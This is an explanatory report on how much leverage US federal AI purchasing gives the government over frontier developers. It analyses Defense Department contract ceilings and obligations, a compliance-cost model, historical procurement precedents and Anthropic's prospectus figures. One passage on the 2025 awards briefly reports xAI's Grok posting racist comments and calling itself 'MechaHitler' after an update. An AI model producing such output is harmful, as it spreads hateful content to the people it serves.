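# Federal AI Spending and Frontier Developers' Revenues: How Much Leverage Does the US Government Have as a Buyer?

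## How a buyer's leverage over an AI developer is measured

US federal agencies buy artificial intelligence from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) is the government's biggest technology buyer. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of other agencies, and through its OneGov program it negotiates one discounted price for all of them.

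Some policy analysts see these purchases as a way to make AI safer, because the government might be able to change how a developer trains or releases its models by threatening not to buy them. This purchasing leverage depends on everything the developer would lose if it lost the contract, and on what it would have to give up to comply with the government's request. News coverage tends to report only the contract's headline value, which is not enough to determine either.

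### The case for procurement as a lever

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, has made the fullest argument that the government can influence AI developers through its purchasing. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that agencies can turn this invitation into a requirement through ordinary purchasing. An agency can make participation a pass/fail condition of bidding, or it can score bidders higher for having participated. Tillipman thinks the scoring preference is often more powerful at first, because companies adjust before anyone announces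 a mandate.

The federal government has influenced vendors through purchasing requirements before. FedRAMP, its security authorization for cloud services, began as guidance from the White House budget office and soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies. Congress later wrote it into law. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Other large customers started asking for the same accessibility paperwork, and vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain separate federal and commercial lines. Requirements can spread this way even if the government makes up less than half of the market.

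In *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 11, 2026), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged Trump to consider awarding federal contracts only to developers that have completed a pre-deployment evaluation and received a "greenlight for release". Carson recommended this as a step the administration could enforce immediately. The letter also asks for mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act and, with help from Congress, an enforcement office that can impose civil penalties, so Carson evidently does not expect contract conditions to be enough on their own.

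In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a May 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease put more weight on other buyers imitating the government. Private companies that want safe products struggle to tell which models are safe, so they may copy the government's purchasing requirements, and a developer can use the government's trust as a selling point with cautious corporate customers. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* made a similar point in March 2026 about defense contracts, whose terms can become de facto rules beyond the military. An earlier academic version of the argument, *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), compares procurement benchmarks with the Food and Drug Administration's premarket process for medical devices. The parallel is loose because a device maker that fails to get clearance cannot sell the device to anyone, while a developer that loses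 federal sales keeps the rest of its market.

### The case that the government is too small a customer

Skeptics usually start by dividing the value of a government contract by the developer's annualized revenue. TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir* (2026) calculates that a $200 million government award equals 0.8% of OpenAI's rumored annualized revenue of $25 billion in early 2026. *The Thirty-Minute Proof* (2026), by the Substack writer seldondance, puts Anthropic's contract at less than 1.5% of its annualized revenue of about $14 billion. Companies give up customers of that size for many reasons.

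Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) considers how easily buyer and seller can replace each other. It argues that because the leading models perform about equally well and both sides are free to deal with someone else, the 2026 break between Anthropic and the Defense Department was probably the best outcome for each of them. A law article on the program of the Law and Technology Workshop is more pessimistic about public buyers in general. It calls procurement "a blunt regulatory instrument" and blames state agencies' limited bargaining power, poor information and reliance on generic contract templates.

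The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they are often counting different losses. Federal revenue can be tiny, and losing it can still hurt a developer a lot. TBR, which calculated the 0.8% figure, calls the strategic effect "much bigger" because Anthropic's exclusion made OpenAI the default substitute for defense buyers, which should bring OpenAI follow-on sales and support its valuation. Gertz and Kilcrease favor procurement as a lever, but they also report that industry insiders expect businesses to become the largest source of AI revenue.

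Tillipman (2026) raises a further doubt, unrelated to size, in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. She argues that contracts are a poor substitute for public law because they bind only the parties who signed them and leave the government to interpret what is lawful. She is criticizing the use of contracts to restrain the government's own surveillance and weapons, and she thinks the same contracts restrain suppliers very well.

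### Five money terms

Much of the confusion about size comes from numbers that measure different things.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract ceiling | The most the government may spend under a contract, not a promise to spend it | Anthropic's two-year defense agreement of July 2025 had a $200 million ceiling, as Tillipman reports |
| Obligation | Money the government has legally committed to pay under a contract | An agency that signs a $5 million order under a $200 million ceiling has obligated $5 million |
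| Run-rate revenue | A recent month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a full year | Revenue of $2 billion in March gives a run rate of $24 billion, whatever the company earned in the other months |
| Valuation | What investors' latest purchase or market price implies the whole company is worth | Investors who pay $1 billion for 1% of a company value it at $100 billion |
| Federal share | A developer's yearly revenue from federal buyers divided by its total yearly revenue | $200 million out of $50 billion is 0.4% |

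The Substack calculation for Anthropic mixes two measures, dividing a two-year spending ceiling by a one-year revenue rate. Spread evenly, the $200 million ceiling is $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of $14 billion, half the original figure. Even that is an upper limit, because the department never promised to spend the money. Calculating the true federal share would require the amount Anthropic earned from federal buyers in a year.

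A company's valuation is an even worse denominator, because it reflects all the profit that investors expect the company ever to make and so should not be compared with a single year's contract. Valuation still matters for leverage, because news of a federal ban could lower it. A 1% fall in the value of a $100 billion company would cost its owners $1 billion, five times the most that a $200 million contract could have paid.

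### When a developer gives in

Suppose a developer cares only about profit, and the government threatens to stop buying unless it meets some condition. It should accept when

K < p × (mF + S + G)

where

- K is the compliance cost: what meeting the condition costs the developer, including revenue delayed or forgone;
- p is the chance that the government carries out its threat;
- F is yearly federal revenue and m is the profit margin on it, so that mF is the direct loss, the profit that disappears when federal buyers themselves stop paying;
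- S is the spillover loss, the profit that disappears because contractors, other customers or investors react to the developer's exclusion;
- G is the value of the future federal sales that it gives up.

The federal share is F divided by total revenue. It does not measure p, S, G or K. Two developers with the same 0.4% share could face very different threats if one sells mostly to consumers and the other through cloud platforms and defense contractors.

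S can be large because federal rules also affect contractors' suppliers. Tillipman describes a 2026 Energy Department clause on AI neutrality that applies to subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a clause, a lead contractor must certify that it complies with its contract, and it risks liability under the False Claims Act if a failure by its AI supplier makes that certification false. It will therefore tend to include the government's terms in its own contract with the developer. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum also told defense and intelligence agencies to end, where the law allows, contracts with firms whose conduct shows a pattern inconsistent with its AI policies, including contracts on which those firms are only subcontractors. The harshest measure is a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from certain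 defense work. A developer can therefore lose business even if it has no federal contracts and its federal share is zero.

S can also be negative, because some customers will like a company better for having refused. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observed that downloads of Anthropic's assistant Claude rose when the company lost its defense business in 2026. This is only weak evidence about profit, though, because downloads bring in much less than corporate contracts do.

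G explains some otherwise odd prices. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their products for $1, and Google asked $0.47. F is practically zero at those prices, yet the companies competed for the business. Shadid, in *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government*, compares this strategy to that of Palantir and SpaceX, which used cheap pilots to win lucrative long-term contracts. Dubach, in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (2026), adds that government contracts bring steady revenue for several years, even if a rival releases a better model, and puts the Defense Department's AI budget at $13.4 billion for fiscal 2026, up from $1.8 billion the year before. That figure covers a whole budget category, and frontier developers can expect to win only part of it, but a developer considering G will still give it more weight than last year's receipts.

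The government's own need for the product limits p, because ending a contract also hurts the buyer. Tillipman's March article cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available. If Schneier on Security is right that the top models are nearly interchangeable, that dependence should be short-lived, and threats become more believable as switching gets easier. Precedent also affects p. Tillipman argued in June that the other developers learned from Anthropic's exclusion what can happen to a company that defies the government. They also saw a court temporarily block the exclusion, so a developer estimating p has to account for the chance that a court will intervene.

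K, the cost of complying with a condition, varies more than anything else in the inequality. By May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models, some of them unreleased, and had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. A contract condition that only required those companies to let the center test their models would add little to their existing costs, so a weak threat might be enough. Carson's condition would cost more, because the developer also has to account for the chance that officials withhold approval. A demand to change how a model is trained could cost far more, and the burden would not be only financial. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, with missions beyond profit, and a company that objects to a condition on principle behaves as though K were higher.

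A buyer's leverage is measured the same way whether or not the condition it sets makes AI safer. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that the government may use its position to get companies to relax or remove safeguards, particularly for military and police work.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, $200 million of it from federal buyers, and a profit margin of 50%. Its federal share of revenue is 0.4%. If federal buyers leave, the direct loss in profit is half of $200 million, or $100 million a year.

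Suppose the government's condition delays a new model by two weeks, and 10% of the developer's revenue depends on the release. Two weeks of revenue is $50 billion × 2/52, or about $1.92 billion. A tenth of that is $192 million, half of which is profit. K is therefore about $96 million, almost exactly what the developer would lose in a year by walking away from its federal customers.

This simplifies by counting deferred revenue as lost revenue. A developer loses almost nothing if customers start paying two weeks late and then stay two weeks longer. But Gertz and Kilcrease give a reason to count most deferred revenue as lost. A frontier model usually makes money for only a short time, because a more capable rival tends to appear within a few months, so the developer may not recover two weeks of lost revenue later.

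Because the direct loss and the compliance cost are so close, the developer's decision depends on S and G. If it expects no spillover and no future federal sales, and is certain that the government will follow through, accepting leaves it $4 million better off than refusing. With the same expectations about sales, it refuses once p falls below 0.96. At p = 0.5, S and G together must be worth at least $92 million for it to accept, and at p = 0.25 they must be worth at least $284 million. Losing a few large corporate accounts could be enough to reach $92 million, which at a 50% margin is the profit on $184 million of sales, or under 0.4% of this developer's revenue.

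The profit margin doesn't affect the comparison between K and the direct loss, since it multiplies both. The comparison is therefore between the federal share of revenue (0.4%) and the fraction of a year's revenue that the condition defers (10% × 2/52, or 0.385%). So the federal share is the right measure for a condition of this kind only when the threat is certain and the developer has nothing else to lose. The same comparison shows that a buyer loses leverage as the developer's other sales grow. If commercial sales take the developer's revenue to $100 billion while federal sales stay at $200 million, K doubles to about $192 million and the direct loss stays the same.

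Longer delays raise K quickly. The June executive order allows the government up to 30 days of early access, and a draft had allowed 90. If early access delayed the release by the full period and the same 10% of revenue depended on that release, K for the invented developer would be about $205 million at 30 days and $616 million at 90. In practice, a developer could run the government's tests alongside its own and lose much less. The result also depends on the length of the ban, since a three-year exclusion would triple the direct loss, and on the number of releases the condition covers.

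### Integrated circuits and airbags

The US government has been a decisive early customer with nearly all of a market and with hardly any of it.

In 1962 federal agencies bought all the integrated circuits produced in the United States, worth $4 million, according to figures in Slomovic's RAND paper *Anteing Up* (1988). These circuits combine many electronic components on a single chip. The federal share was still 85% in 1964 but fell to 37% in 1968, when output had grown to $312 million. Private firms had been wary. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor maker, decided against using integrated circuits in its 360 series of computers. Prices above $100 for many components had also put off industrial and consumer manufacturers, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965).

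Two purchasing decisions started large-scale production of integrated circuits. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. According to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*, the Apollo computer took 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each. That comes to $4 million to $6 million. Slomovic explains that such modest sums had a large effect because high prices for the first units made it worthwhile for companies to invest, and large orders let them learn to manufacture more cheaply. Noyce, then head of Fairchild's semiconductor division, similarly wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that the military gave companies a market and a motive to build production capacity.

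All this is better evidence that F and G attracted suppliers than that a threat could force them. The government was paying generously for something its suppliers badly wanted to sell. Suppliers became reluctant later, after the commercial market had outgrown the military one. Between 1960 and 1977, federal purchases of semiconductors of all kinds rose from $258 million to $536 million, while the federal share of the market fell from 48% to 12%. Chipmakers lost interest in the military's special requirements, so in 1979 the Defense Department started a program to develop the very fast chips it needed, which eventually cost nearly $1 billion. The program restricted commercial use of the results. Intel refused to take part from the beginning, and both Intel and Advanced Micro Devices gave the possible security restrictions as a reason. In the inequality, K was a risk to their commercial business,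 and no military order was big enough to cover it.

GSA's airbag order was far smaller. In the early 1980s the agency asked carmakers to bid on 5,000 cars with driver-side airbags for a federal fleet that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader put at 84,000 vehicles. General Motors opposed the specification. Only Ford bid, Nader wrote in a later column, and it delivered 5,000 1985-model Tempos. In *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (September 1984), GAO estimated the extra cost to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), GSA's partner in the purchase, at $1,050 per car, or about $5.3 million in total.

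GSA bought another 1,500 airbag Tempos from the 1987 model year, and the Defense Department bought 300 of the 1985 cars, according to a 1989 NHTSA letter. By then NHTSA had counted 167 crash deployments across its demonstration fleets, which also included police cars with retrofitted airbags, and knew of no airbag that had failed to deploy as designed. Ford began to offer airbags as an option on the Tempo and the similar Topaz. The insurer Travelers began converting its whole fleet and soon had almost 2,000 of the cars, according to Nader, who credits the competition that began with GSA's order for Chrysler's later conversion to airbags. Nader is not a neutral source, since he says he persuaded the head of GSA to make the purchase. But if he is even partly right, Ford gained far more from the customers who came after GSA than from GSA itself. Spillover can reward a company for agreeing to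 the government's terms as well as punish it for refusing, and in this case the government also paid the compliance cost.

A federal mandate could also explain what followed. On July 11, 1984, three months before the first of GSA's cars were due, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole signed an order requiring driver's-side airbags or automatic seat belts in all vehicles by 1989 (Automotive Fleet, *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*, 2004). GSA's purchase may have helped persuade Ford to choose airbags over belts, but Ford would have had to install one or the other anyway.

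## What the developers earn and what investors value them at

Anthropic is the only frontier developer with public accounts that cover little besides AI. OpenAI is still private, and Google and xAI belong to much larger companies whose accounts combine AI with advertising or rockets. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19.

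### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. In February 2026 it was about $14 billion, the figure seldondance used as a denominator. By late May it had passed $47 billion, more than triple the February level (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that an amended prospectus of November 10 put it at about $81 billion on October 31. Run-rate revenue therefore grew about ninefold in ten months.

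Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times a month of subscription fees. Most of its revenue comes from usage fees, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. According to the filing, nobody outside the company has verified the number, and it can include payments from customers later found to have broken Anthropic's usage policies. Anthropic also warns in the filing that growth in the run rate will slow, perhaps sharply.

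Anthropic has earned less than its run rate suggests. In 2025 it earned nearly $4.6 billion, about half its run rate at the end of that year. It earned $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). The amended prospectus gives $11.555 billion for the second quarter and $16.956 billion for the third. Many news reports give $16.8 billion for the third quarter, which is the figure Anthropic gave prospective investors on October 14, before it published the accounts. Four times the third-quarter revenue is $67.8 billion, about $13 billion below the run rate Anthropic reported for the end of October.

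Anthropic was a much smaller company when the Defense Department made its awards in July 2025. Its revenue from July to September 2025 was $1.382 billion, or about $5.5 billion annualized. The ceiling on its defense agreement averaged $100 million a year, or 1.8% of that annualized revenue. A year later, $100 million was 0.15% of annualized revenue. By then, federal buyers would have had to spend more than $1.2 billion a year with Anthropic to make up the same share of its revenue as the full ceiling would have in 2025.

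### Profit and purchase commitments

Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. By the company's own adjusted measure, it made a profit of $2.463 billion in the third quarter.

Its net losses look far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Much of this was an accounting charge. In the third quarter, for example, $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss was a non-cash charge for changes in the value of convertible notes and similar securities. Losing a customer would not affect such charges, so they don't belong in an estimate of leverage.

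The average operating margin, which was slightly negative in the third quarter, is also the wrong number for m, the profit margin on federal sales, because it includes research spending that would be about the same without federal customers. Losing those customers would save Anthropic only the cost of serving them, which is low. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and another $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, against revenue of $16.28 billion. Serving customers therefore cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which suggests that losing a dollar of federal sales would reduce profit by up to 85 cents. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic could sell the freed computing capacity to someone else. At an 85% margin, losing $100 million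 of yearly sales would reduce profit by $85 million, compared with $50 million at the worked example's 50% margin, but that is still tiny for a company of this size.

Anthropic has committed far larger sums to its suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a total of $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Some of the agreements require Anthropic to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity.

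Most of Anthropic's customers have made no such promises to it. According to Kahn, many of their contracts let them cut usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in that quarter. It has been offering discounts to large customers who sign multi-year deals with minimum payments.

The bill for the coming year is slightly larger than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Federal sales of $100 million would cover 0.14% of it, so losing them would hardly affect Anthropic's ability to pay, while slower growth among commercial customers would affect it much more. The commitments also make Anthropic more vulnerable if a federal ban scares off commercial customers. If enough companies left to reduce an $81 billion run rate by 5%, Anthropic would lose about $4 billion a year in revenue and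 still owe its suppliers as much as before.

### OpenAI, Google and SpaceX

*Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the latest estimate of OpenAI's run-rate revenue, which the Financial Times cut from about $68 billion to $50 billion in October 2026 because of a calculation error. The Nasdaq index fell 1.25% on the news. The federal share is small under either estimate, since $100 million a year is 0.15% of $68 billion and 0.2% of $50 billion.

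OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about what counts as revenue. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and records the platform's cut as a marketing expense. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese report on the draft prospectus. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice. The platforms' cut was about $351 million in 2025, or 7.6% of revenue. If that share has stayed the same, subtracting the cut would lower Anthropic's $81 billion run rate by about $6 billion and still leave it well ahead of OpenAI.

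Google's models bring in money through several businesses of its parent company, Alphabet. Google Cloud, which sells the models alongside storage and computing, is the business closest to a federal AI contract. Its revenue grew 103% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, Ehsan reports. Google Cloud's revenue was therefore about half as large when the Defense Department made its awards, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about a twelfth of its later size. Amazon's rival cloud business took in $45.98 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and $100 million a year would be about 0.05% of that business's annualized revenue.

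SpaceX, which now owns xAI, went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.75 trillion (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). That valuation also covers SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, so it is a poor guide to xAI's value. SpaceX and Alphabet also profit from Anthropic's growth. Together with Amazon and Microsoft, they account for at least $389.9 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments.

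| Company | Amount | Date | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.382 billion | July–September 2025 | Revenue earned in the quarter |
| Anthropic | $16.956 billion | July–September 2026 | Revenue earned in the quarter |
| Anthropic | About $81 billion | October 31, 2026 | Run-rate revenue |
| Anthropic | $965 billion | Late May 2026 | Valuation in a private funding round |
| Anthropic | About $1.2 trillion | December 4, 2026 | Valuation at the market price |
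| OpenAI | About $25 billion | Early 2026 | Run-rate revenue, rumored |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion | October 2026 | Run-rate revenue, press estimate |
| Google Cloud | Up 103% in a year | July–September 2026 | Growth in quarterly revenue |
| SpaceX, including xAI | $1.75 trillion | June 2026 | Valuation at listing |

OpenAI and xAI were private in July 2025 and did not have to publish accounts. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in valuation by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

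### Converting lost revenue into lost value

A contract brings in money each year, while a valuation is a single sum for all future profit. Dividing a contract's yearly value by a valuation is like dividing a tenant's yearly rent by the price of the building. The result is small even if the tenant pays most of the building's rent.

In late May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, CBS News reported, when its run rate was $47 billion. Compared directly with the valuation, $100 million a year looks like 0.01%. To make a fair comparison, first work out how much investors paid for each dollar of revenue:

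$965 billion ÷ $47 billion ≈ 20.5

If each dollar of yearly revenue supports $20.50 of value, losing $100 million of yearly revenue removes about $2 billion of value. That is 0.2% of the $965 billion valuation, and $100 million is also 0.2% of the $47 billion in yearly revenue. The two percentages always match under this method, because losing ΔR of yearly revenue R reduces the valuation V by (V/R) × ΔR, a fraction ΔR/R of the total. The conversion gives a dollar amount that shareholders would notice, but the federal share of revenue already gives the percentage loss.

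The multiple of valuation to revenue depends on which revenue figure is used. Anthropic's $1.2 trillion valuation was about 15 times its October run rate and 18 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Shares Plunge Over 9% After Record IPO Debut* (2026) puts the valuation at roughly 40 times annual sales. At the $1.3 trillion valuation after the first day of trading, that multiple implies sales of about $32 billion, close to Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Depending on the multiple, losing $100 million in yearly sales would correspond to a loss of $1.5 billion to $4 billion in value.

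This conversion assumes that the lost sales would have lasted and grown as fast as the rest of the business. Investors pay 20 times revenue because they expect revenue to multiply. A contract that paid $100 million a year for two years and then ended would bring in $170 million of profit at an 85% margin. Losing it should reduce the company's value by about that much, which is far less than $2 billion.

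The conversion can also be much too low, because a federal ban might change how fast investors expect the whole company to grow. A simple formula for the value of a company that grows at a steady rate forever shows how much this matters:

V = mR / (r − g)

Here m is the company's long-run profit margin, r is the yearly return that investors demand and g is the expected growth rate. If m is 50% and r exceeds g by 2.5 percentage points, the company is worth 20 times its revenue. If a ban lowers the growth rate investors expect by 0.1 percentage points, the gap widens to 2.6 points and the company's value falls by 3.8%. A company worth $965 billion would lose about $37 billion, or 18 times the loss from the simple conversion.

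The $37 billion figure is not a forecast for Anthropic, because no company grows ninefold in ten months and then settles immediately into steady growth. But the formula explains why companies valued at many times their revenue are sensitive to doubts about their future. A slower-growing company with the same margin, worth 5 times its revenue, would have a gap of 10 points between r and g, so the same 0.1-point change would reduce its value by only 1%.

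Any of this would be hard to check against Anthropic's share price. The stock was priced at $83 in the offering, rose above $111 on its first day and closed just above $97. Four sessions after the debut it was below $83. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, puts the loss at nearly $500 billion, presumably counting from the first-day peak. On December 4 the stock closed at $91.88, up 10.98% for the day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). The prospectus implies about 13.1 billion shares, so that day's rise added about $119 billion to the company's market value. A $2 billion loss from a canceled contract would be too small to detect among moves of this size. Anthropic was also still private when it lost its defense business in early 2026, so it had no daily share price to show how investors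 reacted.

### How much of the revenue comes from government

Anthropic said that contracts with government agencies account for less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The figure deserves some caution because it appears in a photo caption above a report based on Reuters' reading of the prospectus, and is missing from the Reuters report that Business Standard published, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). That report quotes the prospectus as warning of possible "material revenue losses" from federal actions. The warning is consistent with a small government share of revenue because it also covers losses from other customers.

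If "annual revenue" means 2025, government agencies paid Anthropic less than $46 million that year. A defense award spent evenly up to its ceiling would have brought in up to $50 million in the second half of 2025, so the disclosure is weak evidence of how much of the ceiling the Defense Department used. The figure may include payments from state or foreign governments, which would make the federal share smaller, but it may also leave out federal use of Claude sold through contractors or cloud platforms.

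Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $550 million, according to 金融界. Each paid at least twelve times as much as all government agencies together. Investors guess that the two are the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, but nobody has confirmed it. Both tools also offer models from Anthropic's rivals, so they could shift their spending fairly easily. If the guess is right, either could threaten Anthropic with a much larger direct loss than the US government could.

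Large customers have since become much more common. By September 30, 2026, about 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous twelve months, and more than 1,900 had brought in at least $1 million. A federal government spending $100 million a year would be a valued customer, but there would be many others to sell to if it left.

Anthropic depends even more on the companies that resell its models. In 2025, 47% of its sales reached customers through Amazon and Google, up from 32% in 2024 and 11% in 2023. Both companies also supply much of its computing power and own large stakes in it. A federal rule that made them reluctant to carry Claude could threaten almost half of Anthropic's sales.

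No comparable breakdown is public for OpenAI. Parameter reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had also registered for an IPO, but companies can keep the financial details confidential until 15 days before they begin presenting the offering to investors. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, so it may not have to disclose how much of its revenue comes from government for months.

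## The Defense Department's 2025 awards to four developers

Many estimates of the government's leverage over AI developers start from a contract ceiling of $200 million, which comes from the Defense Department's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), signed the OpenAI agreement in June and announced all four on July 14. CDAO (2025) described their purpose as developing "agentic AI workflows", in which AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little human help.

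The four companies' offerings differed somewhat. Anthropic planned to build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data and to help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Google was to provide cloud access to its AI chips, along with a tool for running AI agents, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). OpenAI's prototypes were for office work and frontline operations.

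xAI was only two years old, and it launched a government sales division the same day. A week earlier, an update to its chatbot Grok had led it to post racist comments and call itself "MechaHitler", as Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, recounts. The department went ahead with the award anyway, so it was evidently not using this purchase to punish bad model behavior.

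### Contract length and type

Sources disagree about whether the agreements last one year or two. The Defense Department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) gives an estimated completion date of July 2026, while Anthropic says its agreement lasts two years. Award records on HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract data, support Anthropic. They show that the agreements with Anthropic (*Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*), Google (*Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013*) and a company called AIQ Phase LLC (*Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590015*) all run from July 15, 2025 to July 14, 2027. The AIQ Phase agreement must be the xAI award, since xAI is the only one of the four developers left over.

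OpenAI's agreement was originally a one-year deal ending June 15, 2026, but the department later extended it to June 15, 2027, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*. Spreading each ceiling over two years is therefore reasonable, although in 2025 OpenAI could have hoped to earn its $200 million in one year.

All four awards are prototype other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as binding agreements that let the department fund research and prototypes without following all the rules for ordinary contracts. All four are also "fixed amount" agreements, so the department pays agreed sums rather than reimbursing the developers' costs.

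A prototype agreement can be worth much more to a company than it pays, because the Defense Department may later give the company a production contract without a new competition. The department's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), which announced OpenAI's award, also lists such a production contract. The Navy gave the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. It did so without a competition, under an exception for production work that follows a prototype. In the inequality, a prototype agreement can therefore have a small F (current federal revenue) and a large G (the value of future federal sales).

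### Money committed so far

The department obligated $1,999,998 to each developer at signing, which is 1% of the ceiling. The four obligations total just under $8 million, while headlines implied $800 million. OpenAI's award guaranteed only a small part of its headline value, although Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted it with big technology contracts that do the same.

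A low obligation on the first day is weak evidence of what the department will eventually spend. On July 14 the Air Force also announced a contract worth up to $464 million for running an air base, and it initially obligated $15,000. Later records are better evidence. As of March 31, 2026, more than nine months into OpenAI's agreement, the department had still obligated only $2.0 million in total. By then it had extended the agreement by a year and raised its recorded value by one dollar.

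The HigherGov entries for the other three developers date from August 2025, so they do not cover later payments. Other public sources are also incomplete. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, explains that other transaction agreements do not appear on USAspending, the government's public spending website, because they fall outside the main federal purchasing regulation. An older database did include them, but its replacement requires users to log in. Poulson also reports that a security researcher inserted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI into official records. A search that finds no further payments therefore does not prove that there were none.

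Poulson found one payment that most coverage had missed. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, gave OpenAI a one-year agreement for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists $3.5 million obligated, compared with $2 million under OpenAI's better-known award. The two obligations total $5.5 million, which OpenAI earns in just under an hour at its estimated October 2026 run rate.

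The direct agreements also leave out sales through other companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department had accessed a special government version through Anthropic's partners. CDAO also offered several developers' models through existing systems such as Ask Sage and Maven. Anthropic partnered with Palantir, a data-analysis company, on classified networks.

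These indirect sales could be much larger. When Anthropic sued the government in March 2026, its chief financial officer told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone was at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Even $200 million would be 100 times the $2 million the department obligated to Anthropic at signing. Anthropic had reason to emphasize its losses because it was asking the court to stop the government's actions. The estimate is also a projection for a fast-growing company and does not show how much the department had already paid. Still, the obligation clearly understates what Anthropic had to lose from defense work.

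### The awards as a share of revenue

Spread over two years, the full ceiling is $100 million a year. As a share of Anthropic's October 2026 run rate of about $81 billion, that is:

$100 million ÷ $81 billion ≈ 0.12%

Anthropic was taking in about $9.2 million an hour, so its revenue would have reached $100 million in roughly 11 hours and the $2 million actually obligated in 13 minutes.

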